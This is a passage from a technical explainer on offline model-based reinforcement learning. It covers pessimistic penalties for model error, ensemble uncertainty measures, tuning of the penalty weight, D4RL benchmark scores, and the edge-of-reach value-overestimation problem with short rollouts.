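The guarantee is for *partial coverage*, which means that the dataset covers some good policy but not necessarily every policy. For a comparison policy π, let C be the coverage ratio defined above, with π in place of the optimal policy. If the class contains m models, one of which is the true one, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy π̂ satisfies

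η_M(π̂) ≥ η_M(π) − c₁/(1−γ)² × √( C ln(c₂m/δ) / n )

for every π at once, where n is the size of the dataset and c₁ and c₂ are constants. If π takes an action that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the guarantee for that π is empty, but it still holds for the others. Full coverage, which older theory often required, would need a finite limit on C for all policies together. The learner can't check C, since it doesn't know where π would go in reality, but it doesn't have to, because the algorithm never uses C.

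Uehara and Sun also prove the result with a smaller coefficient, which compares the candidate models' error on the state-action pairs π visits with their error on the dataset. An action missing from the data then does no harm if every model that fits the data predicts its effects correctly. For example, when a state consists of separate components, the data need to cover what influences each component, but not every combination of components.

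For problems with finitely many states and actions, this more general guarantee requires more data than that of Li, Shi and colleagues by a factor of (number of states) × (number of actions)/(1−γ), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, that factor is 4,000.

For neural networks, the bound requires an impractical amount of data. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^(32,000,000) possible settings, so ln m is about 22 million. With γ = 0.99, C = 1, a permitted loss of 10, and both constants set to 1, the formula requires about 22 trillion transitions. Counting settings this way probably overstates how flexible a trained network is, but the requirement is about 22 million times the size of a dataset of a million transitions.

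The model class also has to contain the true dynamics. A network that always predicts a single bell curve can't represent a foot that either grips or slips. Even with a suitable class, finding the worst network consistent with the data for every policy is hard, and methods that train models adversarially only approximate it. Uehara and Sun propose an easier algorithm that repeatedly draws a random model from those that are plausible given the data and improves the policy a little in it. Its guarantee holds on average over a prior distribution of environments, not for each one.

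### Why total variation distance suits robots badly

Suppose the true next position of a robot's foot follows a bell curve, and the model predicts a bell curve of the same width with its centre m standard deviations away. The total variation distance between them is

D = 2Φ(m/2) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Difference between the centres, in standard deviations | D | Penalty per step with λ = 99 |
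|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 68 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 94 |

If the foot's position has a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres, a prediction that is off by 0.4 millimetres gives a distance D of 0.95. With a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the prediction can be off by 40 centimetres for the same distance and penalty. Small errors in several numbers also add up. If each of the half-cheetah's 17 numbers has independent noise and the model is off by a tenth of a standard deviation on each mean, D is 0.16 and the penalty is 16.

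This problem gets worse as the environment becomes less random, until any two different predictions are at total variation distance 1. In the simulators for D4RL's running robots, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. The usual model predicts a bell curve, which gives any single point a probability of zero, so its total variation distance from the true dynamics is exactly 1 at every state and action, even where the curve is centred on the right answer. On this standard benchmark, the only admissible estimator with values up to 1 is therefore u = 1 everywhere, which penalises good and bad predictions equally. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 99 per step, the best policy on a task that ends when the robot falls would make it fall immediately.

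More data wouldn't help, even in an environment that follows bell curves. A second environment could pick each next state from a trillion points drawn in advance from the same bell curve. A thousand samples from it would almost certainly contain no repeats, so they would look exactly like samples from the curve. The model's distance from the truth could be 0 in the first environment but would be 1 in the second. No method can give a bound below 1 that holds in both, so a learner has to assume something about how smooth the true distribution is.

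### Wasserstein distance and its unknown constant

The Wasserstein distance between two bell curves of the same width is the distance between their centres, which is 0.4 millimetres in the first case above and 40 centimetres in the second.

One can also estimate it from samples. If an outcome is a single number within a range of 10 centimetres, the Wasserstein distance between 1,000 samples and the true distribution is at most 4.3 millimetres with 95 per cent confidence. *Simple bounds for convergence of empirical and occupation measures in 1-Wasserstein distance* (Boissard, 2011) derives bounds for much more general spaces, under an added assumption that in effect rules out heavy tails. However, the distance can shrink much more slowly when an outcome consists of many numbers. With 17 numbers per outcome, halving it can take 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as many samples.

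A robot with continuous states hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so there is usually one sample per state and action and not a thousand. A limit for a new pair has to come from its neighbours. Suppose that the dynamics involve no randomness, and that two state-action pairs a distance r apart always lead to next states at most L_T × r apart. The model's error at any pair is then at most

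(distance from the prediction to a neighbour's recorded next state) + L_T × (distance to that neighbour)

If the nearest recorded pair is 2 centimetres away, the prediction is 1 centimetre from the next state recorded there, and L_T is 1.5, the error is at most 4 centimetres. If the value function changes by at most L = 10 per metre, the penalty is about 0.4. This is an admissible estimator and small enough to be useful, but it depends on L_T and L.

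The data can show that an estimate of one of these constants is too low, but can't confirm that it is high enough. If two recorded pairs 1 centimetre apart led to next states 3 centimetres apart, L_T is at least 3, but it could be much larger somewhere between the recorded points, for instance where a foot just catches the edge of a step. The value function's constant is harder to bound because the data don't include values. One could derive it from other smoothness constants if Timor and colleagues' condition γK < 1 held, but it probably doesn't for legged robots.

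The measured error and L also both depend on how we choose to measure distance between states. A robot's state mixes positions, angles and speeds, so someone has to decide how many metres per second count as much as a metre. Tennenholtz and Mannor note that when states are images, the ordinary distance between them may mean very little.

A penalty based on Wasserstein distance is therefore only as reliable as the guess for L. If the true L near the edge of a drop is 100 per metre and the learner uses 10, it subtracts 0.4 where it should subtract 4. Since the penalty is proportional to L, guessing L amounts to choosing the penalty weight by hand.

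## What do practical methods use instead of total variation distance, and how well does it work?

Practical methods estimate the model's error with an ensemble of learned models, because a learner can compute every member's prediction at any state and action. Some estimates use the spread that each member predicts, and others use how much the members disagree. None of these estimates is an upper bound on the true error, so subtracting one doesn't guarantee a lower bound on the true return. Yu and colleagues write that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", but found it accurate enough to produce good policies.

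### The substitutes

Suppose an ensemble has N members, and member i predicts a bell curve for each number in the next state. Let μ_i be the list of that member's means and σ_i the list of its standard deviations. Let ‖x‖ be the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a list x.

| Measure | Formula for u(s,a) | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation | largest ‖σ_i‖ over all members i | MOPO |
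| Largest disagreement | largest ‖μ_i − μ_j‖ over all pairs i, j | MOReL |
| Ensemble variance | average of σ_i² + variance of μ_i across members | general machine learning |
| Log-likelihood variance | variance, across members, of the log probability of one sampled next state | LOMPO |
| Leave-one-out KL | KL divergence between one member and the rest combined | M2AC |
| Value disagreement | standard deviation, across members, of r + γE[Q(s′,a′)] | MOBILE |

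Yu and colleagues used the largest predicted deviation, rather than the average, to be cautious. The choice made little difference on the half-cheetah jumping task, where returns were 4,141 with the largest and 4,166 with the average.

For MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues trained four models and treated a state-action pair as unknown when any two predicted means were further apart than a threshold. The threshold in their theory limits total variation distance, but the one in their experiments is a setting the user tunes.

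The ensemble variance combines the noise that the members predict with the disagreement between their means. The *ensemble deviation* is the square root of this variance. Lu and colleagues noted in 2021 that this was a standard measure of uncertainty elsewhere, but that offline methods with a dynamics model rarely used it.

LOMPO, an offline method for images, and M2AC, an online method, compare whole distributions. LOMPO draws a next state from one ensemble member, computes the log probability density each member gives that state, and takes the variance of the results. M2AC picks a member at random and combines the others into a single bell curve. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the chosen member and that curve, which is the average difference in their log probabilities over outcomes drawn from the chosen member.

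MOBILE, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures disagreement about value. For each member, it computes the bootstrapping target r + γQ(s′,a′), averaged over the next states that the member predicts. The penalty is the standard deviation of these targets across the members. Of the six measures, it is closest to G, the error in expected value that appears in the telescoping lemma. If the members disagree only about which of two equally good rooms a robot will enter, MOReL's measure can be large, but MOBILE's is correctly 0. However, MOBILE's measure depends on Q, which is still being trained and may also be wrong.

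Tennenholtz and Mannor replace ensemble disagreement with the average distance from a state-action pair to its nearest neighbours in the dataset, measured using the model's internal representation.

### Why none of them is an upper bound

The table below shows three situations in which the next state is a single number and the ensemble has three members. The error is the distance between the average prediction and the true average.

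| Situation | Predicted means | Predicted deviation | True outcome | Error | Largest predicted deviation | Largest disagreement | Ensemble deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, plenty of data | 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 on average, deviation 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No data, members differ | 0, 3, 6 | 0.1 | always 8 | 5 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.5 |
| No data, members agree | 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | always 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

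In the last row, every measure is close to zero even though the error is 5. The measures of LOMPO, M2AC and MOBILE would be exactly 0 because the three predicted distributions are identical.

Ensemble members can agree and still be wrong because they learn from the same dataset, use the same type of network, and often differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Lu and colleagues also point to *feature collapse*, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation. The network then treats an unfamiliar state like a familiar one and makes a confident prediction.

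Raising the penalty weight doesn't solve the problem. To cover an error of 5 with an ensemble deviation of 0.1, the learner would have to multiply the deviation by 50. The same factor would give a penalty of 100 in the noisy situation, where the model is exactly right. If the penalty uses the largest disagreement between ensemble members instead, no factor is big enough, because the disagreement is 0. The learner also can't find the right factor, because it doesn't know the errors.

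Adding more members makes a shared mistake less likely but can't rule it out. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, draw ten models from a larger pool and evaluate each action with the five that predict the lowest value, giving the most weight to the lowest prediction. They prove that the result is approximately a lower bound if the true dynamics are very likely to be among the ten. A trained network almost never matches the true dynamics exactly, though they consider the condition easy to meet with good data and many models. In their half-cheetah experiment, the pessimistic return did stay below the true return throughout training.

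Another weakness of the predicted deviation is that it measures noise in the environment, not a lack of data. It is only 0.1 in the middle row of the table, although the members disagree widely. It is 2 in the top row, so MOPO would penalise a correct prediction.

This matters less on D4RL's running robots, whose simulators have no randomness. The noise the network learns there is its own error on the training data, which may be why MOPO's measure works as well as it does on this benchmark.

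MOPO's measure may do worse on noisy tasks. Lin and colleagues tested several methods on a task in which the learner must sell a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate moves at random. MOPO scored 64.7, while their own method, PhyB, scored 101.6 and TD3+BC, a simple method without a dynamics model, scored 100.4. But COMBO, which uses a dynamics model without estimating its uncertainty, scored 55.0, so penalising noise is unlikely to be the only cause of poor results on this task.

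### How closely they follow the model's real errors

A measure that isn't an upper bound may still be useful if it is larger where the model is worse. Lu and colleagues tested this in 2021 for all the measures above except the nearest-neighbour distance and MOBILE's, which didn't exist yet. They used the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states as the true error. They justified this choice by the Wasserstein bound, since the Wasserstein distance between two single points is the distance between them.

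In the transfer test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the errors on other datasets for the same robot, which different policies had collected. In the replay test, they took rollouts from the five most exploitative policies and checked each prediction in the simulator, which is closer to the conditions in which a penalty is used.

The table shows *rank correlations*. A correlation is 1 if a measure ranks the predictions in the same order as their true errors and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

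| Measure | Transfer, half-cheetah | Transfer, hopper | Replay, half-cheetah | Replay, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

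The ensemble deviation did best or tied for best in every column, though its lead over MOPO's and MOReL's measures is small. If the measure and the error follow a joint normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.61 means that the measure is higher for the worse of two random predictions about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rank correlation of 0.79 raises this to about 80%.

On half-cheetah, the four better measures all did clearly worse in the replay test than in the transfer test, so they were less reliable on exploitative rollouts, where the learner needs them most. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting errors in these rollouts requires better penalties. On hopper, the two tests gave similar results.

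The two measures that compare whole distributions, LOMPO's variance of log-likelihoods and M2AC's leave-one-out KL, had almost no correlation with the error on half-cheetah. Log-likelihoods are very sensitive to the predicted standard deviation. In the middle row of the earlier example, if LOMPO draws a next state of 0 from the first member, the variance of the log-likelihoods is 585,000. If every member predicted a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the variance would be about 37,000, although the members would disagree just as much about the mean. The leave-one-out KL depends on which member M2AC happens to pick. With the original standard deviation of 0.1, it would be about 2.9 for the second member and 6.7 for either of the others. Lu and colleagues note that LOMPO's measure was designed for a different type of model, and M2AC's for online learning with much less data.

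A high rank correlation doesn't make a measure an upper bound on the true error. A measure that is always a hundredth of the true error has a rank correlation of 1 and a linear correlation of 1, because neither depends on scale. Lu and colleagues computed linear correlations, which show how closely two quantities follow a straight line, to learn about the shape of each penalty's distribution. In the replay test, these were only 0.42 to 0.55 for the four better measures. MOPO's penalties tended to bunch at the high end, so they did a poor job of distinguishing bad predictions from very bad ones.

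### Detecting bad predictions during a rollout

Along a single rollout, errors tend to come in spikes: the model makes a few very bad predictions, then becomes accurate again. Averaged over many rollouts, the error grows with the number of steps, which Lu and colleagues attribute to spikes becoming more likely. They suggest that penalising the bad steps and continuing may be better than ending the rollout, as MOReL does. But accurate predictions after a spike don't mean that the rollout is back on course, because the replay test checks each step from the state the model has reached, which may be one the real robot would never reach.

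Lu and colleagues then tested how well each measure detects spikes, which they defined as errors above the 90th, 95th or 99th percentile. They did the same for steps unusually far from the data, using the distance to the nearest recorded state-action pair. The scores below are for the ensemble deviation. Each is the chance that a randomly chosen spike, or unusually distant step, has a higher penalty than a randomly chosen ordinary step.

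| Percentile | Detecting large errors | Detecting distance from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 95th | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 99th | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Large errors are rare, so even a detector with scores this good gives many false alarms. For the worst 1 per cent of errors, the ensemble deviation had an *average precision* of 0.25, which means that, averaged over different thresholds, only about a quarter of the steps it flagged were real spikes. The figure was 0.20 for MOPO's measure and 0.26 for MOReL's. A hard threshold would therefore reject many accurate predictions or miss many of the spikes.

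The penalties detected large errors better than distance from the data did, though the two scores were close for the most extreme 1 per cent. In one hopper rollout, the model made a large error near the data and accurate predictions far from it. Penalising model error is therefore different from keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Lu and colleagues suggest that methods with a dynamics model may succeed because they produce new states and actions for which the model is still accurate. But their measure of distance is crude, because it combines positions, angles and speeds as if they had the same units.

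### MOPO's original scores

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with the same kind of training loop without a penalty on twelve D4RL datasets. Each cell gives the normalised score without the penalty, then MOPO's score.

| Dataset type | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 30.7 / 35.4 | 4.5 / 11.7 | 8.6 / 13.6 |
| medium | 28.3 / 42.3 | 4.9 / 28.0 | 12.7 / 17.8 |
| mixed | 47.3 / 53.1 | 49.8 / 67.5 | 22.2 / 39.0 |
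| medium-expert | 9.7 / 63.3 | 56.0 / 23.7 | 7.6 / 44.6 |

MOPO did better than the version without the penalty on eleven of the twelve datasets, with an average score of 36.7 compared with 23.5. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since MOPO has an extra setting, the penalty weight. Results also varied widely between runs. On the medium walker2d data, MOPO's standard deviation was 19.3, more than its average score on that dataset.

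MOPO scored 23.7 on the medium-expert hopper data, far below behavioural cloning's 111.9. It also did worse than some methods without a dynamics model on the medium datasets. Yu and colleagues suggest that the actions in a single policy's data vary too little to train a model that generalises well.

They also varied the penalty while keeping the rest of MOPO the same. In this comparison, disagreement is the largest distance between any member's predicted mean and the ensemble's average. The figures are returns, not normalised scores.

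| Penalty | Half-cheetah, mixed | Walker2d, mixed | Half-cheetah jumping | Ant at 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

Removing the penalty made no difference to the average return on the mixed half-cheetah data, but it made a very large difference on the two tasks that required new behaviour. However, the jumping result without a penalty varied so much between runs that its average means little. Whether MOPO used either of the two measures mattered much more than which one it used.

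### How much tuning changes the scores

Yu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 1 and 5 and rollouts of one and five steps on each dataset, with a few other weights in two cases, and reported the best result. To see how much better MOPO could do with a wider search, Lu and colleagues reran it with its original settings, then used *Bayesian optimisation*, which chooses each new trial from the results of earlier ones. The search covered the six penalties they had compared, the weight λ, rollouts of up to 50 steps and ensembles of up to 15 models.

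| Dataset | Chosen penalty | λ | Rollout steps | Models | MOPO rerun | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half-cheetah random | ensemble deviation | 6.64 | 12 | 10 | 32.7 | 31.7 |
| half-cheetah mixed | ensemble variance | 0.96 | 37 | 11 | 52.8 | 58.0 |
| half-cheetah medium | ensemble variance | 5.92 | 6 | 12 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| half-cheetah medium-expert | largest predicted deviation | 4.56 | 5 | 7 | 67.6 | 104.2 |
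| hopper random | ensemble deviation | 4.46 | 47 | 6 | 4.2 | 12.1 |
| hopper mixed | largest predicted deviation | 5.90 | 5 | 7 | 66.7 | 90.8 |
| hopper medium | ensemble deviation | 37.28 | 42 | 7 | 17.3 | 69.3 |
| hopper medium-expert | largest predicted deviation | 39.08 | 43 | 12 | 24.9 | 105.8 |
| walker2d random | ensemble variance | 0.21 | 12 | 10 | 13.6 | 21.7 |
| walker2d mixed | ensemble deviation | 2.48 | 47 | 13 | 37.6 | 65.8 |
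| walker2d medium | ensemble deviation | 5.28 | 14 | 8 | −0.1 | 79.7 |
| walker2d medium-expert | ensemble deviation | 0.99 | 37 | 12 | 46.2 | 97.1 |

The average score rose from 34.2 to 65.2, with statistically significant gains on nine of the twelve datasets. On the medium-expert hopper data, the search kept MOPO's own penalty but used a much larger weight, much longer rollouts and more models, and the score more than quadrupled. So MOPO's original score there was low largely because of its settings, not its measure of uncertainty.

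The chosen weights range from 0.21 to 39.08. Three are below 1, although the paper gives the search range as 1 to 100. Weights that multiply different measures aren't directly comparable, but even for the ensemble deviation alone, they range from 0.99 to 37.28.

The right weight can also change with the number of models. If the members' predictions of a single number are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest disagreement between any two averages about 2.1 with four members, 2.7 with seven and 3.5 with fifteen. Adding models therefore raises MOReL's measure even if the models' errors stay the same. The ensemble deviation changes much less, so it is easier to tune.

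The shape of the penalty matters too. In the search, the ensemble variance never gave high scores on hopper, but its square root, the standard deviation, did. On half-cheetah, the variance worked better. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance, so the variance penalises large deviations more heavily.

Lu and colleagues also tried one setup on all twelve datasets, using the ensemble deviation, ten models and 20-step rollouts. They adjusted λ during training to bring the average penalty close to a fixed target. This setup averaged 49.0, so almost half of the gain from tuning did not require separate settings for each dataset. Taking the better of two such setups on each dataset raised the average to 57.8.

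### What tuning does to the guarantee

In the theory, λ is a constant set by the discount factor and the range of the rewards. In practice, λ has to convert a measure such as a deviation in metres or radians into a loss of return, and make up for any underestimate of the error. Yu and colleagues therefore let the user choose λ. They say it should be larger than the theoretical value if the measure underestimates the true error, and smaller if the measure greatly overestimates it.

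Tuning the penalty weight λ for the best real performance does not ensure that the bound is valid. If a valid bound requires a penalty so large that the policy performs badly, tuning will select a smaller λ, for which the bound may not hold.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, measured the effect of the penalty's weight in their own method, NEUBAY. NEUBAY normally has no penalty, but ends a rollout when the ensemble disagrees more than it does anywhere in the dataset. They added a penalty equal to λ times the disagreement, divided by the average disagreement in the dataset. On the twelve D4RL datasets, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with λ = 0.2, 73.1 with λ = 1 and 57.4 with λ = 5. The effect varied widely between datasets, and no single weight was best for all of them. On the medium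 hopper data, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while heavy penalties significantly lowered the scores on most of the low-quality datasets.

A learner can't choose the penalty weight λ by comparing returns in the model. Increasing λ can only lower the best penalised return, so maximising that return over λ would always give λ = 0. Comparing policies by their unpenalised return in the model would favour those that exploit the model's errors. A learner can't choose λ from held-out data either, because the data come from the behaviour policy rather than the policies being compared.

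Researchers therefore commonly test candidate policies in the true environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. Ni and colleagues state that they tuned two settings per dataset by such testing, and that the methods they compared theirs with were tuned the same way. Lu and colleagues began their search with 20 random settings for each dataset, and each setting produces a different policy. They hope that better methods for evaluating policies from recorded data will make such searches possible without access to the environment.

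Results with fixed settings are a better guide to what an offline learner could achieve. Lin and colleagues, for example, used the same ensemble size and the same number of pessimistic models on every D4RL dataset. On three medium-expert datasets, other choices would have given higher scores. But researchers usually develop their default settings on D4RL, so good results there don't show that they will work on a new task.

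### Benchmark standings in 2026

Scores on D4RL's running robots have risen a lot since 2020. The table shows averages over the same twelve combinations of robot and dataset type that Yu and colleagues used. PhyB's average comes from the individual scores that Lin and colleagues report, and the other averages come from Ni and colleagues.

| Method | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | penalty on the largest predicted deviation | 70.3 |
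| EDAC | no dynamics model | 76.0 |
| MOBILE | penalty on value disagreement | 80.0 |
| NEUBAY | no penalty, long rollouts | 80.1 |
| PhyB | the most pessimistic half of ten models | 81.7 |
| VIPO | pessimism with a dynamics model | 83.6 |

MOBILE's average is almost 10 points higher than MOPO's. Most of that lead comes from a few datasets, especially the medium hopper data, where MOBILE scored 106.6 and MOPO 62.8. On the mixed data for hopper and half-cheetah, the two scored within half a point of each other. MOBILE's higher average is consistent with the idea that a penalty should measure errors in value, but it doesn't prove it, because the methods may also differ in settings and implementation.

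PhyB scores slightly below VIPO on the twelve datasets they share. Its published average, 91.0, is much higher than VIPO's because it covers 18 datasets. The six extra datasets come from expert policies and full training histories, and PhyB averages about 110 on them. The gaps between the leading methods are small compared with the variation between runs on some datasets. For instance, NEUBAY's standard deviation on the medium walker2d data was 23.0.

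The dataset versions also differ. MOPO's average of 70.3 is nearly twice the 36.7 that Yu and colleagues reported. Newer data probably account for part of the increase, and a different implementation or settings may account for the rest. Lu and colleagues used the original version of D4RL, v0, in which the hopper data include many low-return episodes. The hopper episodes in a later version, v2, have higher returns. According to Lu and colleagues, Kidambi and colleagues' average of 64.4 for MOReL is from v2, so it can't be compared directly with the 65.2 for tuned MOPO or with the original 36.7.

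A single table can also mix versions. Ni and colleagues ran their own method on v2, but the four half-cheetah scores they list for COMBO are identical to those in a v0 comparison by Lu and colleagues.

Differences between papers and code make it even harder to tell which ideas work. Lu and colleagues found that MOReL's published code has no HALT state, although that state is central to the theory, and that its penalty for entering unknown regions differs from the paper's. They concluded that MOReL might outperform MOPO because of its pessimistic MDP, or because it has a better policy optimiser or dynamics model.

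## Is model error really what makes these methods fail?

The lower-bound theory counts a policy's visits in the model over whole episodes, but most practical methods stop each rollout after a few steps and use the value function to estimate the rest of the return. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that cutting rollouts short in this way causes most of the failures on D4RL, and that penalties for model error help mainly by accident.

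### Why researchers cut rollouts short

Janner and colleagues derived a *branched-rollout bound* for a learner that starts its rollouts from states that an older policy visited. Let η_branch(π) be the return if the older policy acts in the real environment up to some point and the new policy π then acts for k steps in the model. If rewards are at most r_max in size,

η_M(π) ≥ η_branch(π) − 2r_max [ γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) + k ε_m/(1−γ) ]

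Here ε_π is the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The model error ε_m is the total variation distance between the model and the true dynamics, averaged over the states the new policy visits, at the time step where that average is largest.

The terms with ε_π account for starting from the older policy's states. They add up to γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)², which shrinks as the rollout length k increases. The term with ε_m accounts for model error and grows with k. Making rollouts one step longer improves the bound as long as ε_m is below γ^k ε_π. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π, and 6 steps if it is 95 per cent of ε_π. If ε_m is as large as ε_π, the bound is best without the model.

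A learner can measure the model's error only on states the older policy visited. To allow for the change of policy, Janner and colleagues first replaced ε_m with the measured error plus 2ε_π. That sum always exceeds γ^k ε_π, so the best rollout length is zero. To justify using the model, they measured how fast its error actually grows as the policy changes, and found that the error grows more slowly when the model has more training data.

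The bound is far too loose to predict returns. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, it allows a gap of about 1,690 r_max at the best rollout length, although no two returns can differ by more than 200 r_max. It still explains why a short rollout can be a sensible compromise, and the experiments supported this. On hopper, Janner and colleagues got the best results by raising k from 1 to 15 during training, but one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies than shorter rollouts.

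They also compared a trained hopper policy's returns in the model and in reality. The two were highly correlated, and on other robots the model tended to underestimate the real return. They concluded that a policy may not exploit the model at all if rollouts are short enough.

A model is more accurate in some places than in others, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) ends each rollout where the ensemble becomes too uncertain, instead of at a fixed length. Its bound covers only the region where the model is accurate. Short rollouts depend heavily on the value function, but neither bound has a term for errors in it. If the reward is constant and γ is 0.99, the first five steps supply only 4.9 per cent of the return.

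### Edge-of-reach states

Suppose the environment is a chain of four states, and the dataset contains only A and B.

A → B → C → D

In each state, the robot can stay or move one place to the right. Only staying in A earns a reward, which is 1 per step, so with γ = 0.9 the best policy stays in A for a return of 10. The model is exactly right, and rollouts last two steps.

| State | Earliest step at which a rollout can reach it | Does training update its value? |
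|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (in the dataset) | yes |
| B | 0 (in the dataset) | yes |
| C | 1 (from B) | yes |
| D | 2 (from B), the last step | no |

Bootstrapping updates the value of the state where a transition starts, using the value of the state where it ends. No rollout continues from D, so D appears only at the end of transitions. Training uses D's value to compute targets but never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call a state like D *edge-of-reach*, meaning that some policy can reach it in the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner.

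If the value function starts with a value of 50 for D, moving right is worth 45 in C, 40.5 in B and 36.5 in A. The policy therefore leaves A and heads for D, where it earns nothing. If D's value were too low instead, the policy would avoid D, with little harm. So even though the model here has no errors, training favours overestimates in the value function, much as it favours model errors that raise the predicted return.

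In a table of values, D would stay at 50. A neural network can make things worse, because an update to one state also changes the values of similar states. Suppose the network always gives D 1.2 times the value it gives C. Each update sets C to 0.9 times the value of D, which multiplies both values by 1.08, so they double every nine updates.

An error in the last state's value is multiplied by γ for each step back towards the start of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, 95 per cent of the error remains at the start of a five-step rollout, but only 0.7 per cent at the start of a 500-step rollout.

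Offline methods without a dynamics model have a similar problem with actions that are missing from the data. A dynamics model lets the policy try those actions, but only in states where the rollout continues. The rollout ends when it reaches an edge-of-reach state, so the policy never tries any action there.

The online version of the method should have less of this problem. If the policy reaches D in the real environment, D enters the dataset and becomes a starting state for later rollouts, and training then corrects its value. This may be one reason short rollouts worked for Janner and colleagues without a penalty.

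### The experiment with the true dynamics

If model error is the only problem, a perfect model should solve it. Sims and colleagues tested this by using D4RL's own simulators as the dynamics model, while still starting short rollouts from recorded states. With a perfect model, the disagreement between ensemble members is zero. The simulators are also deterministic, so the predicted standard deviation that MOPO uses as a penalty is zero too. Methods that differ only in such penalties therefore become the same loop without a penalty.

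Each cell in the table gives MOBILE's normalised score with a learned model, then the score with the true dynamics.

| Dataset type | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 74.6 / 72.2 | 106.6 / 17.2 | 87.7 / 7.2 |
| mixed | 71.7 / 72.2 | 103.9 / 71.5 | 89.9 / 7.9 |
| medium-expert | 108.2 / 84.9 | 112.6 / 6.1 | 115.2 / 7.7 |

The average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. All three walker2d scores and two of the three hopper scores collapsed, but half-cheetah scores held up well on the medium and mixed data. More varied data should leave fewer states out of reach, which fits the relatively good hopper score on the mixed data. But data variety doesn't explain the walker2d results, where the score on the mixed data was no better than the other two.

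The scores for the learned model are identical to those that Ni and colleagues list for MOBILE, so they probably come from an earlier publication, and differences in code or settings may account for part of the gap. Sims and colleagues ran another test that avoids this weakness. They blended the learned model's predictions with the true outcomes in different proportions and ran MOPO with each blend on the medium-expert walker2d data. Even with the penalty weight retuned, MOPO still failed as the model approached the true dynamics.

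Sims and colleagues conclude that every method based on such penalties fails in this way, but the experiment doesn't establish this for MOReL because it doesn't test MOReL's procedure. Ni and colleagues point out that MOReL used a HALT state and rollouts of up to 500 steps. Its value estimates therefore depended much less on states at the end of a short rollout.

The result shows that training can fail without any model error in methods that use short rollouts. It doesn't show what goes wrong when the model is learned, since model error and the other cause of failure could then both be present.

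### Tracing the failure to the value function

With a learned model and no penalty, the estimated values on the medium-expert walker2d data rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, the policy would have to earn about 10⁸ at every step to reach such values. Sims and colleagues compared the rewards it received in the model with the true ones.

| Dataset | Average reward in the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
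| half-cheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| hopper mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A reward of 3.96 at every step gives a return of 396. Wrong predictions of the next state can't explain values of 10¹⁰, because no policy's return in any model can exceed 100 times the largest reward in that model. Unless the model predicts enormous rewards somewhere the rollouts never went, these values are wrong even as predictions of what would happen in the model. In model exploitation, by contrast, the model does give the policy a high return. The comparison can't rule out some exploitation as well, since an ordinary overestimate would be too small to notice next to an error of this size.

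Sims and colleagues then tested the cause directly in a small artificial environment, where the state is a point in the plane and each action moves it. Rollouts used the true dynamics and started in a central square, but stopped after 10 steps, while a full episode had 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began moving toward places it had never visited, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Values grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the rewards.

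In a second run, the researchers replaced the estimated values at edge-of-reach states with the correct ones. This affected only 0.4 per cent of the states in training, but the policy learned the task. No real learner could make this correction, because it requires the true values. But the experiment is stronger evidence than the benchmark scores, because it changes only the suspected cause. It can't show how common the problem is elsewhere, since the researchers built the environment so that such states would exist.

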